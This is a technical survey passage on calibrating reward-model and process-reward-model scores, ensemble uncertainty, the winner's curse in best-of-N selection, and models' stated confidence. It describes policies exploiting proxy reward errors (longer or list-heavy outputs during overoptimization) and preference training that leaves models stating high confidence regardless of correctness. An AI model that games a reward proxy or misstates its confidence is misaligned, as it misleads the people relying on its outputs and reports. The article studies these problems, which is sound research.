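The method did best for Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never succeeds. Its ECE for R1-Qwen-7B was still very poor, at 0.42. If the success rate over all prefixes is close to the 14% that Park's team measured for whole problems, always predicting a success probability of 0 would give a lower error. With Math-Shepherd's scores, optimal transport more than doubled the error for R1-Qwen-7B, and quantile regression doubled it. Ma and colleagues say that calibration can't fix a PRM that ranks prefixes unreliably, and that their method is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

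These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Park and colleagues. The raw ECE for the same PRM and model on AIME is 0.77 in one paper and 0.51 in the other, so the two evaluations must already differ before calibration.

### Doubt about the PRM's own estimate

A PRM may score two prefixes 0.7 while having strong evidence for one score and little for the other. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* presents BetaPRM, a model with a second output that distinguishes these cases. BetaPRM predicts an expected success rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which define a beta distribution over the probability of success, with parameters $\mu\kappa$ and $(1-\mu)\kappa$. At $\mu=0.7$, a concentration of 10 gives a standard deviation of 0.14, and a concentration of 100 gives 0.05.

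Knowing which scores are uncertain doesn't correct those that are too high. When Qiao and colleagues trained BetaPRM on problems with images and tested it on four benchmarks, its average ECE was 0.286, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary PRM. Their own model, BayesianPRM, is meant to address both problems. It has 20 output heads on one shared network, each with a fixed random component that keeps the heads from all learning the same function. A small additional network estimates which heads should get the most weight for each prefix. It learns this from how well each head's score predicted the number of successful completions from held-out prefixes.

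The last step shifts the weight towards the heads with lower scores. If $w_m$ is the weight of head $m$ and $r_m$ its score, the new weight is proportional to

$$w_m\,e^{-r_m/0.05}$$

This is a strong correction. If two equally trusted heads give 0.8 and 0.6, the lower one gets 98% of the weight and the combined score is 0.60 instead of 0.70. But the combined score is still a weighted average, so it can't fall below the lowest head's score. The formula also doesn't account for which model is in use. If all 20 heads were trained on a strong model's completions and give a prefix at least 0.8, the combined score is at least 0.8 even when a weak model has to continue.

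BayesianPRM lowered the average ECE on the four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186 when InternVL3-8B, an open model that accepts images, wrote the solutions. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote them, the average fell from 0.226 to 0.158. In a separate comparison, every method could use a held-out fifth of the data for calibration, with fresh completions from InternVL3-8B. The average ECE was 0.126 for BayesianPRM, 0.187 for quantile regression, and between 0.280 and 0.297 for temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. The researchers left out optimal transport because its code was not public.

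Better calibration brought only small gains in accuracy. When the PRM picked the best of 16 answers from InternVL3-8B, accuracy over the four benchmarks averaged 56.5% with BayesianPRM and 55.0% with the ordinary PRM. A majority vote among the 16 answers, which needs no reward model, averaged 54.3%. BetaPRM did slightly better than BayesianPRM on one of the four benchmarks, MathVerse. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the majority vote was the best method on MathVision, at 22.0% against 21.5%. The best strength for the downward correction varied between benchmarks, so a developer would need labelled completions from the intended policy on the intended problems to set it.

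## When the reward model is wrong

A reward score can predict correctness well on test data and still mislead in use. The score may rise with length or formatting, the question may be unlike anything in the training data, or the system may show an answer only because it outscored many others.

### Length, formatting and style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct explanation named quantum superposition and scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. The Platt curve from the earlier example, $\sigma(0.8s-1.5)$, would give all three a probability of about 0.9 of being correct.

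Reward models learn such biases from preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that long responses are over-represented among those annotators choose. Because length helps predict which response was chosen, the model learns to score longer answers higher, even when the extra words add nothing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists similar effects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

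RM-Bench measures how often style outweighs substance. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a good response and a bad one, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold text. The researchers compared every version of the good response with every version of the bad one. The table shows how often three models gave the good response the higher score, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

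| Model | Good response more elaborate | Same style | Bad response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the models tested, but it did worse than guessing when the bad response was more elaborate. It was right on only 28% of such pairs in mathematics and 31% in programming. SOLAR has the opposite bias, towards short responses.

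These models date from 2024 or earlier. Skywork's 2025 model did much better than guessing on RM-Bench in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison, but its average score doesn't show how it handled the hardest pairs.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school-level mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier correct answer of about 480. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was wordy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports reward models whose scores fell as mathematical answers got longer. An operator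 therefore has to measure the direction of the length bias in each model.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. For a new answer with activations $h$, they removed the part that lies along this direction before calculating the score:

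$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy. It didn't work well for two other biases, towards agreeing with the user and towards the writing style of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't capture.

Removing length from the score can also do harm, because people sometimes want a longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but lowered agreement with annotators. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. An operator who only needs probabilities can leave the reward model unchanged and add length as a second input to the calibration curve, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* does. The operator can then check calibration error separately for short and long answers.

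### Current models on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on a wider range of mistakes. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user questions that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of the six categories, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones.

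The table compares the top model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers prompted as a judge:

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The Skywork model still led the ranking when Fein and colleagues tested it in 2026. It almost always recognises an off-topic response, but it fails on a third of the prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". It also trails the much larger general model in mathematics.

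Both benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so even a perfect result on either wouldn't show that one threshold works for all questions.

### Estimating the uncertainty of a score

A reward model scores any text, even text in a language or on a subject missing from its training data, and the score doesn't show that the data was missing. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise such as disagreement among annotators. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

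Distributional reward models predict a mean and a variance instead of a single score. If annotators disagree about which jokes are funny, such a model can learn a large variance for jokes. But the same network learns to predict both numbers from the same training data, so the variance may be as unreliable as the mean on unfamiliar text. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, classes this variance as aleatoric and describes Bayesian reward models as generally more robust on unfamiliar inputs.

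An ensemble consists of several reward models trained with different random seeds. To save computation, developers often train several small output networks on top of one shared language model. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods, takes the mean of the $K$ scores as the reward and their standard deviation as its uncertainty:

$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

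Suppose five reward models score one answer 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Both answers have a mean score $\bar r$ of 2, but the standard deviations $u$ are 0.16 and 2.24. A cautious operator can use a lower bound such as $\bar r-u$, which is 1.84 for the first answer and −0.24 for the second.

The members need a common zero point for this to work. Preference training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so two members can agree on every comparison and still differ by 3 points on every response to a prompt. That difference looks like doubt but reflects only the arbitrary constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on $(r^{+}+r^{-})^2$ to the loss, which pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. This makes the members comparable, but it has the same drawback as subtracting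 a prompt's mean score.

A Bayesian approximation needs only one trained model. The Laplace approximation, usually applied to the output layer, treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution. Its covariance $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the training data provide little evidence about that weight, and its distribution is wide. For a score $r=w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ holds the features that the network computes from the text, the variance of the score is

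$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$$

The variance is large when an answer has features that were rare in training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that a normal distribution has only one peak and that a last-layer method treats the features as certain. If the network maps an unfamiliar text to familiar features, the variance stays small. Developers can also apply the approximation to adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside the network. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Bayesian reward models built this way have reduced the damage from selecting answers by faulty scores.

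*RewardUQ* found that the language model's size and initialization had the largest effect on results. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models and could have done better by starting from a model already trained for reward modelling.

### Why ensemble members share errors

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members do not have in common. Suppose each of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation $\rho$ between any two members' errors is 0.8. The typical spread between members and the typical error of their average are then

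$$\sqrt{1-\rho}=0.45,\qquad \sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}=0.92$$

The error in the ensemble's average is about twice what you would expect from the spread among its members. Adding members hardly helps, because even an infinite number would only reduce the error to 0.89.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the source of the shared errors. They pretrained T5, a small language model from Google, five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run scored each other's picks higher than models from other runs did. An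 ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning therefore misses errors that come from pretraining.

Ensembles with different pretraining runs also selected better summaries. Their picks beat the policy's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes.

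Separate pretraining didn't remove every shared error. When the researchers trained a chat policy against such an ensemble, about half of its replies became lists, compared with 8% of responses in the preference data. A summarization policy's summaries doubled in length. All members rewarded these changes, so the errors didn't show up as disagreement. The researchers suggest that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. The T5 models are small by current standards, but members of newer ensembles also share training data and often a network, as the 20 heads of BayesianPRM do. An operator can treat a large spread in scores as a reason to withhold an answer, but a small spread isn't evidence that the score is right.

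### The best of sixteen wrong answers

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and its wrong answers get scores that vary only by chance, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is then 1.77 on average. The example curve converts a score of 0 to a probability of 0.18 and a score of 1.77 to 0.48. With 64 answers, the highest score averages 2.34, which converts to 0.59, although every answer is still wrong.

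Usually some of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. Let $h^2$ be the share of the variance that does, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_N$ the expected highest of $N$ standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives how far the best score overstates the winner's true quality:

$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

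If half the variance in reward model scores is noise and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma=1$, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.77 above average but is only about 0.88 better than average. Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

A calibration curve already accounts for some of the effect of choosing the highest-scoring answer. If the curve were exact for a given prompt, it would still be exact for the highest-scoring of 16 independent answers to that prompt, because the other 15 scores contain no further information about whether that answer is right. The problem arises when a developer fits one curve to many prompts.

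Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model always answers them correctly, while the other half are impossible for it. The reward model gives a high score to 50% of answers to easy questions and 5% of answers to impossible ones. Among single answers with a high score, the share that is correct is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.05}=0.91$$

With best-of-16, practically every easy question has a high-scoring winner. But at least one of 16 answers to an impossible question also gets a high score with probability $1-0.95^{16}=0.56$. The share of high-scoring winners that are correct is therefore

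$$\frac{1}{1+0.56}=0.64$$

The curve fitted to single answers would still give these winners a probability of 0.91.

Selection also favours high scores, which are rare in a calibration set of single answers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the option with the highest predicted value is worth nothing. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that if answers with higher stated confidence get higher rewards, best-of-N selection can also make that confidence less accurate, even when the reward model has no noise.

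### Reward overoptimization

As a reward model selects from more responses, the quality of the winner can start to fall while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, used a proxy to select responses, and recorded the gold scores of the winners.

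They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the policy's original one. For best-of-N they used

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.84 for 16 responses and about 10 for 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning, in which the policy itself is trained to get higher scores:

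$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 responses, and choosing from more lowers the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data reached higher gold scores.

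If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Since it declines instead, some of the errors must be systematic or not normally distributed. A preference for longer outputs could be one cause, but removing it may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't prevent it.

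Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the training data contain $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

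$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When selecting the best of 16 responses, $K=1.84$ and the limit is $1.92\sigma$, slightly above the $1.77\sigma$ a perfect scorer would achieve. Once $K$ exceeds the term with $M$, further selection cannot raise the limit, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better responses.

They tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then picked from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than it supports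 this particular formula. The experiment used no human labels, and the researchers imitated policy training by reweighting existing responses.

Malik and colleagues tested an ordinary amount of selection by having each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard benchmarks. The resulting performance correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. Those scores predicted training results less well. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some with high scores produced much worse ones because they were built on a different base model from the policy.

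A common safeguard during training is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* recommends increasing the penalty when the reward model is uncertain, which can help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong.

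### Calibrating on selected answers

Developers should calibrate on answers chosen in the same way as those the system will show. For a best-of-16 system, the developer generates 16 answers to each calibration question, scores them all and labels only the highest-scoring one, so 100 labels require 1,600 generated answers. If 60 of the 100 labeled answers are correct, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points. For a group of 20 labeled answers with similar scores and the same accuracy, it is 11 points, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities near a high threshold may need several hundred labels.

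These labels apply only to best-of-16 with that policy and reward model. Labelling all 16 answers costs 16 times as much but also covers smaller values of $N$. The developer sorts the answers to a question from lowest to highest score. In a random subset of $n$ answers, the one in position $i$ has the highest score with probability

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{16}{n}}$$

For $n=16$ the top-scoring answer always wins, while for $n=2$ it wins one time in eight. Weighting the labels by these probabilities gives the accuracy of the winner for each $n$. Gao and colleagues used this kind of weighting to get average scores for many values of $n$ from one set of responses. The extra labels take little effort if a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, but if a doctor has to read each one, labelling only the winners is more realistic. The policy keeps changing during training,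 so the developer has to keep labelling answers from recent versions, especially on hard problems, where the frozen calibration failed in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment.

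## What a model says about its own confidence

A language model can also state how confident it is in its own answer. This requires neither a reward model nor access to token probabilities, so it works with any chat model. But the stated number depends on the prompt, and many models state high confidence whether or not their answers are right. The reward models that developers use in training may encourage this overconfidence.

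### Ways of asking

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence in the same prompt as its answer or in a second one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses one prompt to ask for the model's best guess and the probability that it is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer first, then puts the question and the answer into a second prompt that asks for a confidence rating.

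A language model's next token depends only on the text before it, so if that text is identical, it makes no difference whether the model wrote the answer or a program pasted it in. In tests for *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, pasting a model's own answer back into the same prompt changed its stated confidence by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and dataset. Attribution can matter more; the paper cites a finding that a chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

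The number of guesses also matters. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compared three prompts with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Prompt | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 | 62.7% |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60.2% |

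Asking for several guesses more than halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy by three points. The resulting confidence scores were still far from reliable for ranking answers.

A model can also state its confidence in words instead of numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in different formats. On eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.736 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.790 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.818 with probabilities to two decimal places. With only three words, many correct and incorrect answers get the same rating. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, finer scales again ranked answers better, as measured by AUROC, but calibration error (ECE) was lowest with the three words (0.241) and highest with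 the probabilities (0.328).

### How the prompt changes a comparison

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better than token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. It tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. For each question, it kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating the token probability.

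One version of this text contained just the question. Another was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and its probability. The averages over all 20 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

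By AUROC, stated confidence clearly beats the first of the two token probabilities but loses to the second, although all three scores describe the same answers. With the original prompt, the token probability ranked the answers better in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the prompt also changed whether stated confidence or token probability was the better signal, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie in both comparisons.

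The two token probabilities have almost the same average ECE, but they usually err in opposite directions. The score averaged 0.149 after the question alone, usually well below accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, above accuracy in every combination. An operator who fits a calibration curve in one context can't use it in the other.

Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions even if neither mentions confidence in its token-probability prompt. The paper recommends calculating token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer. It mainly covers short answers in English without written reasoning, though the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. When the models chose among lettered options instead, the better signal by AUROC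 never changed.

The same paper also tested how stated confidence changes with the answer, using pasted-in answers that the model had not necessarily written. Replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the dataset's standard spelling raised stated confidence by 0.114 on average. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. In 22% of these pairs, the wrong answer received higher stated confidence, and in 46% the two tied. Stated confidence was more useful for rejecting answers to a different question, which received an average of 0.183.

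When a model answered a question wrongly, it stated slightly more confidence in its own answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. Stated confidence that has been calibrated on a model's own answers may therefore not stay calibrated when the model checks answers from elsewhere.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when prompted, or it might already have an estimate when it finishes its answer. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for this estimate inside Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models. In their main prompt, they gave the model a question and its answer and asked for a confidence category with no written reasoning.

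They focused on two positions in the text, the line break right after the answer, where the model has not yet processed the request for a rating, and the colon just before the model writes its rating. At each position, they took the difference between the model's activations for high and low ratings and added it to the activations on new questions, a technique called activation steering. Steering at either position moved the stated confidence up or down, but the effect peaked in earlier layers at the line break (21 to 25) than at the colon (30 to 35). Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

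The activations at the line break might have represented the answer itself instead of confidence in it. To test this, the researchers copied activations from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. These changes were larger than those from copying between questions with similar ratings.

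In a further experiment, the researchers blocked attention from one token position to another. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. This suggests that the model forms an estimate as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it later. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no such effect, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, although disrupting the line break alone had little effect in Magistral because the written reasoning carried the same information.

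Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether the estimate only reflected token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore contains information beyond token probabilities.

Both percentages describe how well one can predict the stated number, so the extra information isn't necessarily about correctness. The average token log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of the extra variance may help identify mistakes, and some may come from irrelevant features, such as the spelling differences that changed stated confidence in the other study.

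### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, which gives them a chance to find errors and lower their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to each question in a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and most gave one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

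On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.344 and an AUROC of 0.719. On the eight benchmarks outside mathematics, accuracy was 45%, ECE was 0.469 and AUROC was 0.657. Rewarding the model only for correct answers during training improved its accuracy in mathematics but barely changed the ECE there (0.315). Outside mathematics, ECE rose to 0.515. This kind of reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so it doesn't discourage the model from always stating 0.95.

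### How reward models favour high stated confidence

Reward models trained on preferences can encourage overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, both models stated a wide range of confidence values before the training and mostly high values afterwards.

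To find out whether reward models could cause this, the researchers used RewardBench, in which each prompt comes with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. There were four conditions:

| Condition | First response | Second response |
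|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen | Rejected |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low confidence | Rejected, high confidence |
| Chosen response twice | Chosen, high confidence | Chosen, low confidence |
| Rejected response twice | Rejected, high confidence | Rejected, low confidence |

They tested ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses no separate reward model, but one can calculate an implied reward from the probabilities that the language model gives to each response.

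When the responses contained only answers, both models usually preferred the chosen response. When the confidence scores were reversed, they preferred the rejected response much more often, even though the two responses still differed in quality. When the responses were identical except for the confidence score, both models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

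Preferring high confidence on a good response is reasonable, so the bias shows most clearly in the pairs where the same rejected response appears with high and low confidence. A reward model that tracked quality would favour the low-confidence version. Leng and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data rarely contain requests for confidence or responses that state it. The reward models therefore had little chance to learn what confidence scores meant. "Rejected" means only that a response is worse than its alternative, so the experiment measures bias relative to quality, not strictly to factual correctness.

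### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tested two ways of removing the bias during training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

PPO-M changes the reward model. The developer attaches a high number $h$ and a low number $l$ to both the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$, and fine-tunes an existing reward model with the loss

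$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+,h)-r(x,y^+,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^-,l)-r(x,y^-,h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher when it states high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected response higher when it states low confidence. After this fine-tuning, the reward model scored rejected responses higher when they stated low confidence, and its choices between responses without confidence statements hardly changed.

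PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the system calculates the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining text and compares the score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The policy's stated confidence $s$, scaled from 0 to 1, then adjusts the reward:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Stating high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average. Suppose that average is 1. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.8 if it states 0.2. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 with the higher confidence and 0.2 with the lower.

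Neither correction requires correctness labels, but neither gives the policy a reason to state an accurate probability. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so the policy maximizes it by reporting 1 if the expected score is above average and 0 otherwise. The PPO-M training pairs contain only high and low numbers, with none from 4 to 6. The running average in PPO-C also mixes scores from different prompts, whose zero points can differ, so a poor response to a prompt with generally high scores may count as above average.

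The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. Plain PPO used prompts that never asked for confidence. A second version added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the ordinary reward model. The table shows ECE when the models answered without written reasoning:

| Model and test | Before PPO | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
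| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.796 | 0.816 |

According to the paper, plain PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama3-8B it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on four of six datasets. On each of those four, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so more accurate answers could explain the lower ECE even if the model's stated confidence didn't change.

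PPO with confidence requests is the better test of whether training passes the reward model's bias to the policy, because the reward model scored confidence statements only in that setup. Compared with plain PPO, it raised Llama3-8B's ECE on five of six datasets. AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.505 on SciQ and from 0.582 to 0.511 on CommonsenseQA, so stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect on Mistral-7B was weaker.

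PPO-M and PPO-C had a lower ECE than plain PPO on all six datasets for both models. Much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, not from better ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. After PPO-M, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.011 on SciQ, but its AUROC was 0.509. It answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, so stating 0.9 every time would have given nearly the same result. On GSM8K, where the models had to answer without reasoning, Llama3-8B was right about 10% of the time and still stated confidence around 0.9 after PPO-C.

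The ranking improved more when Mistral-7B could reason before answering. On SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.579 with plain PPO to 0.658 with PPO-M and 0.695 with PPO-C. The corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after plain PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues included PPO-M and PPO-C in a comparison on TriviaQA, and both did poorly. PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and an AUROC of 0.527, and PPO-C had an ECE of 0.361 and an AUROC of 0.544. Asking an untrained Llama-3-8B for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586.

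### Rewarding agreement with a quality score

A developer can use a reward model's quality score as the target for stated confidence, instead of correcting the reward model's bias toward confident statements. *When to Trust LLMs* (Tao et al., 2024) presents CONQORD, a method that rewards a policy for stating high confidence in responses the reward model rates highly and low confidence in those it rates poorly.

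CONQORD needs no answer key, so it can also cover essays and other open-ended responses. But the policy learns to report confidence that reflects the reward model's mistakes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that CONQORD requires human preference data and doesn't address whether stated confidence matches factual accuracy.

In the earlier clock example, the reward model scores the wrong answer, 24, higher, so the policy would get more reward for stating high confidence in it. Training could make stated confidence agree perfectly with the reward score, and an operator who later compared the two would mistake a shared error for confirmation.

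PPO-M and PPO-C share this weakness, because they too treat the reward model's or the annotators' preferences as the standard for confidence.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

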